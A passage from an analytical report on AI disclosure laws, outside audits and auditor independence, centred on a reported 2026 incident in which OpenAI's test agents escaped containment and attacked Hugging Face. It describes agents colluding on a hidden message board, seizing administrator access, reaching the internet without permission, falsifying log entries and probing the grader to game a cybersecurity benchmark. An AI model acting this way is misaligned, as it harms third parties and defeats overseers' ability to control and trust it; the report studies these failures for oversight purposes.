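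Bonta's two claims rest on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, so neither requires proof that the attack was reportable under SB 53. The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. A court would have to find 400 violations by one defendant before those penalties equalled the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The larger threat to OpenAI is probably a court order to change how it works and give up profits from the alleged misconduct.

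OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure, one of the most striking in the complaint, did not come from a publication. IBTimes UK cautions that these are incidents the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state still complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Bonta's office says it doesn't know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI has left detailed questions unanswered, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). An ordinary reader has little chance of getting a full account if a prosecutor with a subpoena can't get one.

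The case could also discourage candour. A company that publishes a frank account of its failures may find it quoted in a complaint, so its lawyers might reasonably advise it to publish less. SB 53 limits this effect by requiring some disclosures, but much of what OpenAI released about its agents went beyond what the act requires companies to make public.

### How publication could lower risk

Disclosure makes a model less dangerous only if five conditions hold: the information is true, it is relevant to the danger, readers understand it, someone who understands it can act, and the company responds by reducing the danger. Suppose, for illustration, that each condition has a 70% chance of holding if the earlier ones do. All five would then hold about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), so a disclosure law could work fairly well at every step and still seldom reduce risk.

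SB 53 doesn't require an outsider to check a document before the company publishes it. The act does protect employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a violation or a serious danger to the attorney general. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report problems internally. An employee who knew that a published claim was false and was willing to speak could therefore reveal it. The California State Assembly analysis notes that an amendment removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, although contractors may see problems that employees don't.

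Companies may also redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they remove and keep the original, much as verifiers must under SB 813, but readers still can't tell whether the material was dangerous to publish or just embarrassing to the company.

A company may disclose accurate information about the wrong danger. SB 53 requires a public report when a company releases a model, but the Hugging Face attack happened during testing and involved a model that customers couldn't yet use. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the state said the attack did not meet the act's threshold for reporting an incident. Most of the act's incident categories require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its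 developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to elicit the deception, and only if the episode shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Legislators had narrowed some of the categories to incidents that caused harm, so the act can miss the warnings most useful before a disaster.

In August, OpenAI called for an amendment to California law that would close part of this gap. It would require developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI made the proposal after the attack had embarrassed it, but the amendment would still be an improvement.

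Readers may also misunderstand a relevant disclosure. Someone deciding whether to use GPT-5.3-Codex could read that it was "High" in cybersecurity without knowing whether this described a danger, a strength or a set of precautions. Specialists who understood the term still disagreed about what it obliged OpenAI to do. Even a clear report may rest on tests that don't measure the danger well.

Readers who understand the danger often can't do much about it. A business that dislikes a company's safety record can buy from a competitor. But cancelling a subscription would not have protected Hugging Face from OpenAI's experiment, which did not depend on Hugging Face's business. Customers might prefer a model with worse safeguards if it is more useful to them and the risk falls on strangers. Voters and legislators can demand new rules, but that takes time. Under SB 53, an injured person can't sue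 for the penalty, so if the attorney general declines to act, the public has to find another law or rely on bad publicity.

The company may respond to pressure without making anything safer. Because SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own framework, a cautious lawyer might recommend replacing a firm promise with a vague one. The act allows this if the company publishes its reasons. Johnston made a similar complaint in February, when he told Nolan that the law set a low minimum standard because companies choose their own plans and may change them as needed.

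### Restaurant grades

For years, the best-known evidence that disclosure can protect people came from Los Angeles County, which in 1998 began giving restaurants hygiene grades to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. They found that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%. They argued that restaurants must have become cleaner, because customers moving to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole improvement.

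Restaurant hygiene grades seemed to meet every condition for disclosure to work. A county inspector assigned the grade, passers-by could understand it at a glance, and a diner who saw a C could eat elsewhere, so the owner had an immediate reason to clean the kitchen.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) challenged the health result in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They expanded the hospital data and added illnesses that doctors and laboratories had to report by law. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before Los Angeles introduced the grades, so a fall in illness afterwards could have been a return to normal.

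Suppose Los Angeles and another region each normally have 100 admissions a year. An outbreak raises the number in Los Angeles to 125, and the next year it returns to 100, a fall of 20%, while the other region's number stays the same. If the county introduced grades between those two years, it would appear to a researcher comparing the regions that the grades had prevented a fifth of admissions, even if no restaurant had become cleaner.

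To check for this, Ho and colleagues repeated the comparison for other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, and found the same apparent effect. This is strong evidence against attributing the 20% fall to the grades. The grades may still have had a smaller effect, which could be hard to detect among ordinary changes in illness. The finding that inspection scores rose also stands, although scores might rise partly because inspectors hesitate to deny a restaurant an A over a single point.

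Anyone who cites restaurant grades to support AI disclosure is therefore relying on a disputed success, even though the harm from restaurants is common enough to be counted.

### Companies named for biased face analysis

The clearest evidence for public disclosure in AI concerns software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ on portraits of members of parliament from several African and European countries. All three made many more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men, and the researchers named the companies when they published the results.

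Raji and Buolamwini (2019) then tested the products again for *Actionable Auditing*. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. The researchers also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named. They used the same photographs and measured how often each product misclassified darker-skinned women:

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error rate, first audit | Error rate, follow-up |
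|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three named companies improved considerably, and those that had not been named did worse in the follow-up. The simplest explanation is that publicity led the three to fix a problem they could have fixed earlier.

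The design can't establish this firmly. The first round didn't include Amazon or Kairos, so they may have been improving just as quickly from a worse start. Five companies are also too few to rule out other differences between them. And because the follow-up used the same photographs, a company could have improved more on similar images than in ordinary use. New photographs would have given better evidence of a general repair, as new questions do when a company retests a model after a failure.

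Raji and Buolamwini also measured accuracy, not harm, and a more accurate product can still hurt people if a customer uses it for surveillance. Their results support the narrower claim that public comparison can lead companies to correct a specific, measurable fault. IBM's remaining error rate shows that the correction may be incomplete.

### New York's hiring law

New York City tried to make publishing audits routine. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have them independently audited for race and gender bias every year. Employers must also post the results publicly and notify applicants about the tool.

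In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

These figures don't show that about 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer has considerable discretion over whether its tool falls within the law's scope, and it doesn't have to publish its decision. When the students found nothing, the employer might have used no automated tool, used one it considered exempt, or ignored the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell a company that obeys the law from one that doesn't.

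The published reports may also have given too favourable a picture. Nearly all showed impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American discrimination cases often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Employers with low ratios had a reason to decide that the law did not cover them, so their results may be missing from the published reports.

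In a hypothetical example, 60 of 100 employers have tools with ratios above 0.8 and 40 have tools with ratios below it. If 18 employers in the first group publish reports and none in the second do, applicants will see only favourable reports, all of which could be completely accurate, although two-fifths of the tools have ratios below 0.8.

Wright and colleagues also found that job seekers had trouble finding and using the reports. Even a well-informed applicant may have little choice, because refusing to apply could hurt the applicant more than the employer. The law combined public disclosure with independent auditors but still fell short because employers could largely decide for themselves whether it applied.

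### Scoring transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI companies publish. Its researchers score each company out of 100, with one point for each indicator it satisfies. The indicators cover topics such as training data, computing power, risks and how customers use the model. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, December 2025).

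The 2025 edition covered 13 companies. IBM scored highest, with 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. Companies disclosed least about the data and computing power they used for training, and about the use and effects of their models after release. The researchers had changed the indicators and added companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, so the fall from 58 to 40 partly reflects a different test and a different group of companies. It does not mean that a typical company stopped publishing nearly a third of what it used to disclose.

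The index measures how much companies disclose, not how safe their models are. A company could score well by thoroughly describing a dangerous model, or badly by keeping a harmless one secret. A high score also doesn't establish that the disclosures are true, that customers understood them, or that the company changed anything because of them. IBM's 95 is good evidence that a large company can disclose far more than most of its competitors do, but a buyer who read it as a safety grade would be falsely assured, even though the score is accurate.

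The index may still help by embarrassing secretive companies, as the face-analysis audits seem to have done. But companies had to make fewer mistakes to improve their results in the face-analysis tests, whereas they can raise their index scores by publishing more, without making their products safer.

### When publication works

The face-analysis companies could not opt out of the comparison because researchers tested their products without asking. The researchers used the same photographs for each product and published a result that buyers could understand. The companies could fix the fault without giving up the product, and the researchers could test it again. In New York, employers decided whether they had to take part, and applicants who found a bad result could seldom do much with it. Restaurant grades had most of the advantages of the face-analysis tests, but the dispute over illness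 shows that even a clear public measure may not reduce harm as much as it first appears to.

SB 53 has some of these advantages. It uses computing power and revenue to determine which developers it covers, which leaves a large developer less room to exempt itself than New York gave employers. The state can also penalise a developer for breaking a promise in its framework. But each company still chooses its own tests and thresholds, so readers can't easily compare companies, and independent researchers can't test a model that a company uses only internally.

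No known study isolates the effect of disclosure on frontier AI risk, and such a study would be hard to design. The leading developers were already publishing frameworks before California required them, so a simple comparison of the years before and after the act would reveal little. All the largest developers also face similar pressure from customers, journalists and other governments, which leaves researchers without a good comparison group. Researchers could count near misses instead of catastrophes, but they would need consistent reports. The annual summaries that California will begin publishing in 2027 won't provide a full count, because developers don't have to report incidents below the act's threshold, such as the Hugging Face attack.

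## Do outsiders find what the company missed?

Supporters of internal review and supporters of outside audit disagree about whether outsiders find serious problems that an AI company's own staff overlook. Judging a case requires knowing who noticed the problem, how long it took and what the company had told the public beforehand. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is unusually well documented, because Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside investigators each published an account of it.

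### Hugging Face finds an intruder

The agents broke in on Saturday 11 July, and Hugging Face had cut them off by Monday 13 July. Its own monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, detected the attack from a combination of signals, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. Hugging Face then used AI tools to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that would usually take days. The company concluded that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, and reported the matter to the police and other authorities. It did not know which model was involved or who was running it.

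Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with other companies' leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the material because they couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. Staff then used an open-weight model that they could run on their own computers.

OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face's announcement. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected any OpenAI data. Two days later OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert about its research systems, where agents under test had been gaining access nobody had given them. OpenAI writes in its technical report that it saw no connection with Hugging Face at the time. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face again. By then Hugging Face had replaced two of those credentials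 and found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

Hugging Face noticed the attack within about two days, and OpenAI took nine days to trace it to its own agents. Hugging Face could see the damage but didn't know where it came from, and OpenAI had not yet understood what its agents had done, although it had their records. OpenAI's staff were already going through the agents' files, so the company might eventually have worked it out alone, but nobody knows how long that would have taken.

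Hugging Face was a victim rather than an auditor, and it would have had nothing to notice if the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network. The case is good evidence that outsiders discover failures that reach them, but much weaker evidence that a hired auditor would have discovered this one. An auditor who came once a year would probably not have been there that weekend, though an earlier visit might have exposed the weak controls.

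### What OpenAI had already noticed

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several of them. OpenAI's own chronology, together with the September incident described earlier, gives the following sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed | What followed |
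|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team, at around the same time | Similar activity continued in June |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | OpenAI's monitoring | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 4 July | Overloaded a shared service until it failed | OpenAI's monitoring, the next day | OpenAI took the service offline and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
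| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face, within about two days | Hugging Face cut off access and told the public on 16 July |
| 19 July | Spread through OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI's monitoring, the same day | OpenAI stopped the test and made the link to Hugging Face on 20 July |
| 20 September | Reached a public chatbot from a run meant to be offline | OpenAI's monitoring, after 15 minutes | The training run stopped about two and a half hours later |

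The decision on 27 June to let the test continue is the hardest to defend. Responders had traced the suspicious activity to agents taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. They could see that the agents were using the shared service, meant to supply software packages, as a message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. When the service failed a week later, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI later dated that takeover to 26 June, the day before the first alert.

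OpenAI then cancelled the agents' credentials, closed the gaps it had found and warned the maker of the software. But the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet know how much the agents' messages mattered. Agents were on the internet again by 8 July, one day after the tests resumed.

For the most part, OpenAI's monitoring worked but its judgement failed. Better alarms alone might have changed little, because staff had already investigated one and decided it was not serious enough to stop the test. An outsider working alongside them with the authority to object might have insisted on a pause, but might also have agreed with the on-call staff, since in June nobody had seen hundreds of agents attack another company together. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

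OpenAI also lets customers of its coding product have a second model review risky actions before they happen, but it was not using this safeguard in these tests. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it checked. The result is plausible, but OpenAI was testing its own safeguard on an incident it already understood.

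Nearly everything the public knows about the missed signs comes from OpenAI. It first described the earlier activity at a security conference in August and gave a fuller chronology on 26 August, three months after one of its teams first noticed the messages. The disclosure was late, but a company that wanted only to protect its reputation would hardly have volunteered the decision of 27 June.

### Six days at OpenAI

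OpenAI invited outsiders to examine what the agents had done. METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, supplied three investigators between them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) came out on the same day as OpenAI's own report.

When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report, it relied mainly on what Anthropic told it. This time the investigators could read the agents' actions and written reasoning for themselves. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, interviewed nine of its researchers and studied about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's work. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board. They could not question the model that had done most of the damage, because OpenAI had blocked access to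 it, even for its own researchers. They also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to ask for what they wanted.

The investigators' experience shows how much a review can depend on the sample. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for known signs of the intrusion, a method that finds behaviour the company already knows about. After the investigators pointed out that the material was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and shared a much larger set, covering nearly all the agents that had used the main board. To check the coverage, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to an agent in the set. They estimated that the agents they could now study were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They revised their findings substantially after each return visit, so a report written after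 the planned two days would have been less accurate.

The investigators could not read that much material in six days. Most transcripts were extremely long, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that about 5% of the agents in the attack were also running on. Wijk and colleagues found that their assistants made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and given it a harmless description. The assistant's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators never caught an assistant lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if one had.

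The work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which is within the range Brundage and colleagues expect an entire AAL-1 audit to cost. OpenAI's cybersecurity filters also hindered the investigators at first, much as other companies' filters had blocked Hugging Face, until OpenAI let them use GPT-5.6 Sol with the filters off. An outsider without OpenAI's help would have had to find another model, as Hugging Face did.

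The investigators can tell readers a good deal about what the agents did, but the agreed scope left out the question that matters most here, which is whether OpenAI should have stopped them in June. OpenAI set the period to be studied as 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators concentrated on the last week. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, which covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration and the part played by the test itself. The agreement excluded the strength of OpenAI's safeguards, how it had investigated the incident and its plans to prevent another. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and had no mandate to check it.

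METR had asked for more than this. According to The Decoder, it wants independent investigators to look for what in a model's training caused such behaviour and to judge whether the developer's fixes would work. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one can give the public basic facts sooner.

### Where the two accounts agree and differ

OpenAI and the investigators agree on the main facts. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the rest. Agents that were supposed to be isolated found one another on the message board and cooperated. The investigators counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which joined the attack. They also found that agents recognised the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, partly because they were inclined to help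 the other agents.

Both accounts also put some of the blame on tasks that may have had no legitimate solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, or 22%, but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

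Agents with the hardest tasks also spent the longest on them, so the figure doesn't distinguish impossible tasks from difficult ones. Still, both groups concluded that agents were much more likely to cheat when they had no legitimate way to proceed.

OpenAI describes the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to find or steal the solutions. Fortune (2026) had similarly reported in late July that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's data. But Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had found a way to produce the expected answers. They didn't use it because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained an answer. They were apparently wrong, since OpenAI was not running such a check, and the answers they already had would have earned a pass.

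If the agents had been seeking only the answers, OpenAI could have removed most of the incentive by keeping answers out of reach. But agents trying to learn how they will be graded have reason to break into anything that might reveal it, including the grading system. Outsiders did not discover the attack, but they added this important point to the company's explanation.

The accounts also seem to conflict over whether the agents falsified their records. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained at least one false entry, in which an agent appeared to take one action while the system carried out another, and at least 96 transcripts showed clear evidence of this. The two statements may refer to different logs. All the false entries they found were small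 and obvious experiments, and the agents seemed to be trying to fool the automatic scorer rather than people.

Even small experiments are worrying, because insiders and outsiders both depend on these records. The investigators could not rule out having missed some falsifications, since skilful ones are harder to spot. The delay in finding the agents added to the uncertainty, because OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had obtained administrator access to the system that held it. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the messages in any important way, but they would have had less reason to doubt the messages if OpenAI had stopped the test in June.

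OpenAI learned some things the outsiders had no opportunity to find. After the attack, its staff reviewed training records the company had held all along and found that cheating had become more common during the training runs that contributed to the research model. In some cases, training had rewarded a model for going beyond what its task allowed. This is probably the most useful finding for anyone who wants to prevent a repeat.

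### California's claim that OpenAI misled the public

California alleges in a November 2026 lawsuit that OpenAI's public statements about its testing were untrue. The state's Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses the company of deliberately removing safeguards from models it knew could carry out cyberattacks. According to Reuters, no other state had sued over the attacks.

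OpenAI's technical report contains a partial answer. A test of what a model can do has to run without the filters that would block it, or the model will look safer than it is. Removing the filters makes it more important to contain the test, and the containment failed.

The complaint and the technical report differ on how OpenAI found out. The complaint says OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face, while OpenAI's chronology says its own system raised an alert on 19 July and its staff contacted Hugging Face the next day. But the chronology also includes the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, which the state could use to argue that OpenAI had reason to know much earlier.

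Whether OpenAI misled anyone depends partly on exactly what it promised. The state says OpenAI assured the public that these tests took place under strict control and constant oversight. The alerts are some evidence of oversight, since a system was monitoring the tests and people responded. The decision to let the June test continue is harder to reconcile with strict control.

The attorney general also writes that OpenAI's models try to deceive the systems that monitor them, according to the Associated Press. The METR and Redwood findings partly support this. Agents did try to deceive an automatic scorer, but the investigators saw little sign of the agents trying to hide from people. The complaint also covers other incidents, including one in June 2026 in which OpenAI's models allegedly reached non-public data on Australian government websites, IBTimes UK reports.

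OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri said in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and correct the behaviour. He also argued that other companies have the same problem. If he is right, that weakens the suggestion that OpenAI is unusually careless, but it doesn't answer the charge that its public statements were misleading. No court has tested the state's allegations.

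### The incidents nobody hears about

Reuters reports that OpenAI and other AI companies have disclosed a series of similar escapes, often weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. A company may disclose late because it didn't know about the escape, because it knew and kept quiet, or because it was warning the victims and making repairs first. The date of an announcement doesn't show which reason applies, so a long delay doesn't by itself prove that internal review failed.

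In other cases, the company found the problem first. OpenAI's monitoring caught the September escape, and its staff found the faults that led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI responded much faster in September than in July, which suggests that it had improved its monitoring, although one quick response to a single agent is weak evidence.

The best evidence that companies find many problems themselves comes from the suit against OpenAI. According to *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (Radar Digital, 2026), the attorney general's office says OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it reported to the office, or about a third at most. Radar Digital is a minor outlet, and the proportion depends on how a loss of control is defined. The total also doesn't show who first noticed each incident or how quickly. OpenAI found earlier misbehaviour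 when it searched old records after July, so its staff may have overlooked some of the 80 incidents when they happened.

Known cases therefore can't be used to calculate how often outsiders find what a company missed. Suppose a company has 100 serious faults. Its staff catch 90 of them and outsiders catch the other 10. If the company announces only 5 of its 90 and the outsiders announce all 10, the public hears about 15 faults, two-thirds of which outsiders found. Readers would think that outsiders find most faults, even though the company found 90% of them. Conversely, a company that advertises its own discoveries and keeps outsiders' reports confidential will look more vigilant than it is. Known cases also leave out the faults that nobody has found.

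In September OpenAI published a framework for reporting such incidents, in which it promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters. This should make the public record more complete if OpenAI keeps to it. But OpenAI still decides what counts as an incident, and if it reports more of them than its competitors do, it may appear less safe merely because it is more open.

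A better estimate would require the company's full list of incidents and an outside search that did not depend on it. Suppose investigators found 20 serious incidents in a random sample of a company's test runs, then learned that the company's own log, finalized before they arrived, already contained 15 of them. The company's catch rate would be about 75%, though with only 20 incidents the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. The estimate would be too high if insiders and outsiders tended to overlook the same incidents, for instance because both used the same AI model to read the records.

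METR and Redwood did a similar check on a small scale, tracing 100 random messages to find out how complete their material was. Nobody has published such a comparison for a company's incidents. It would need details of every incident the company knows of. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that California alleges OpenAI refused to provide these details.

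## Can an auditor stay independent of the company it audits?

Outside investigators need a company's records to find what its staff missed, and the company usually decides whether to share them. In most outside reviews of AI, the company also chooses the reviewers, often pays them, comments on their draft and decides whether to invite them back. Each of these powers can distort the findings even if nobody lies.

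The choice of auditor matters because honest auditors disagree. Suppose a product is unsafe, and each of five honest firms has a 30% chance of wrongly passing it. A company that can learn all five firms' likely verdicts before hiring one can pick the most favourable, much as it could retest a model until it passes. If the firms err independently, the chance of a wrong pass rises from 30% to about 83% (1 − 0.7⁵).

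Payment and the hope of another contract give auditors a reason to settle doubtful points in the client's favour. A company can keep some questions from coming up by limiting the auditors' access, and it can edit the report to remove the evidence that made a criticism convincing. Auditors who expect the company to dispute a criticism may leave it out.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence of how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where those likely to pollute heavily had to hire an outside auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee. Four economists working with the regulator tested a different system for two years and described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013).

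The researchers took 473 plants and randomly selected about half for the new system. At those plants, they assigned auditors at random, and the auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit. Independent engineers then revisited a random sample of the plants to repeat the readings. In the second year, the researchers also tied the auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The other plants went on hiring auditors as before.

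Under the old system, the regulator learned very little from the audits. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (the soot and dust in chimney smoke), when the true figure was 59%. Many of their reported readings were just below the limit. Out of every 100 plants, 59 exceeded the limit but auditors failed only 7, so at least 52 of the 93 that passed were over it. A plant that passed therefore had at least a 56% chance of exceeding the limit, compared with 59% for a plant chosen at random.

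The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people.

The plants also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system. If emissions followed a bell curve, that would make a typical plant cleaner than about 58% of the old-system plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

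Because the researchers selected the plants at random, this is strong evidence that the new system caused the improvement. But they changed several things together, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the random assignment of auditors, the central fund and the repeat visits.

AI auditors face much the same conflict of interest. Developers could pay into a common fund, someone else could assign the auditors, and a second team could repeat part of the work. But AI auditors often have no agreed measure or limit, whereas an engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again with the same instrument and compare the result with a legal limit. A second AI audit would also be far more expensive than a repeat chimney test because it would need access to confidential material. There are only a few frontier developers to share among auditors, compared with hundreds of plants in Gujarat. Most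 AI evaluators can only publish a bad report, while the Gujarat regulator could punish a plant after receiving one.

### Credit ratings and Facebook's privacy controls

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks combined home loans into securities and paid credit rating agencies to judge how safe the securities were. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl (not the Scholl who proposed the term "safety-washing") explains that if an agency employee doubted that a security deserved the top rating, AAA, the bank could take its business to a more lenient agency. An agency that refused to give the rating would lose customers immediately, while the penalty for an undeserved rating might come years later.

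The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded. The commission blamed pressure from the firms that paid for the ratings, but also faulty computer models and too few staff. An agency that sincerely expected house prices to keep rising would have made many of the same mistakes. Without a comparison group like Gujarat's, nobody can say how many of the bad ratings came from the agencies' dependence on their clients.

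Facebook's privacy assessments failed even though a regulator had ordered them. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order requiring Facebook to obtain an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years. Facebook hired PwC, one of the largest accounting firms. For the period from February 2015 to February 2017, PwC concluded that Facebook's controls were effective enough to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' privacy. Facebook had learned from a press report in December 2015 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data. The public learned the scale of the problem only in 2018, when Facebook said that up to 87 million people might be affected.

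PwC examined Facebook management's own claim that its controls worked, much as Google's assessor measured Google against its own goals. This alone could have produced a favourable report, even from an assessor who didn't care about losing the client. In 2019 the commission fined Facebook $5 billion and issued a new order that addressed both problems. The order gave the commission power to approve and remove the assessor, and it required the assessor to gather and test evidence independently rather than rely mainly on management's word.

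### Anthropic pays a business partner

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access comparable to an employee's. Six days later, Anthropic announced that the first would come from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty will red-team models, assess whether they behave as intended and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

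Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, but it said in the same announcement that the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic had already proposed this in June. Anthropic therefore accepts the principle behind the Gujarat fund, but no such fund exists yet for AI, and the company said the work was too urgent to wait.

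Accenture has other reasons to keep Anthropic happy. In December 2025, the companies formed a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Anthropic's model Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). If Faculty published a damaging report on Claude, Accenture might find it harder to sell Claude-based services to its own clients.

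Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's money, and it has a reputation to protect. Its agreement with Anthropic also allows it to evaluate other developers. But having reputations to protect didn't keep rating agencies independent, and the people at Faculty whose jobs depend on this contract may care more about keeping it than Accenture's shareholders do.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". According to The Straits Times, their minimum conditions are that frontier AI companies do not own or govern an evaluator or have "other significant commercial business" with it, and that the evaluator accepts no payment that depends on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the condition about other business. A flat fee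 would meet the payment condition, but an evaluator hoping for a renewal may feel that its next fee depends on its findings.

### An evaluator that declines company money

METR takes donations, but it refuses payment from AI companies and their executives. Although that removes the most obvious conflict of interest, critics still question its independence. The Straits Times reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has pointed to METR's ties with Anthropic's investors and staff. The companies METR works with also give it access to models and free tokens, the units of AI use they normally charge for, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

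METR depends on AI companies for access, and it has been unusually frank about how this affects its work. In early 2026 it assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape human control. The companies had no right to approve the public report. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* discloses that any company could withdraw without the public being told, until that company approved the use of its confidential information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew.

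METR said its need for good relations also affected smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. An evaluator can reasonably leave out weak, minor claims, but if it applies that standard more strictly to criticism than to praise, its report can be too favorable even when every sentence is correct.

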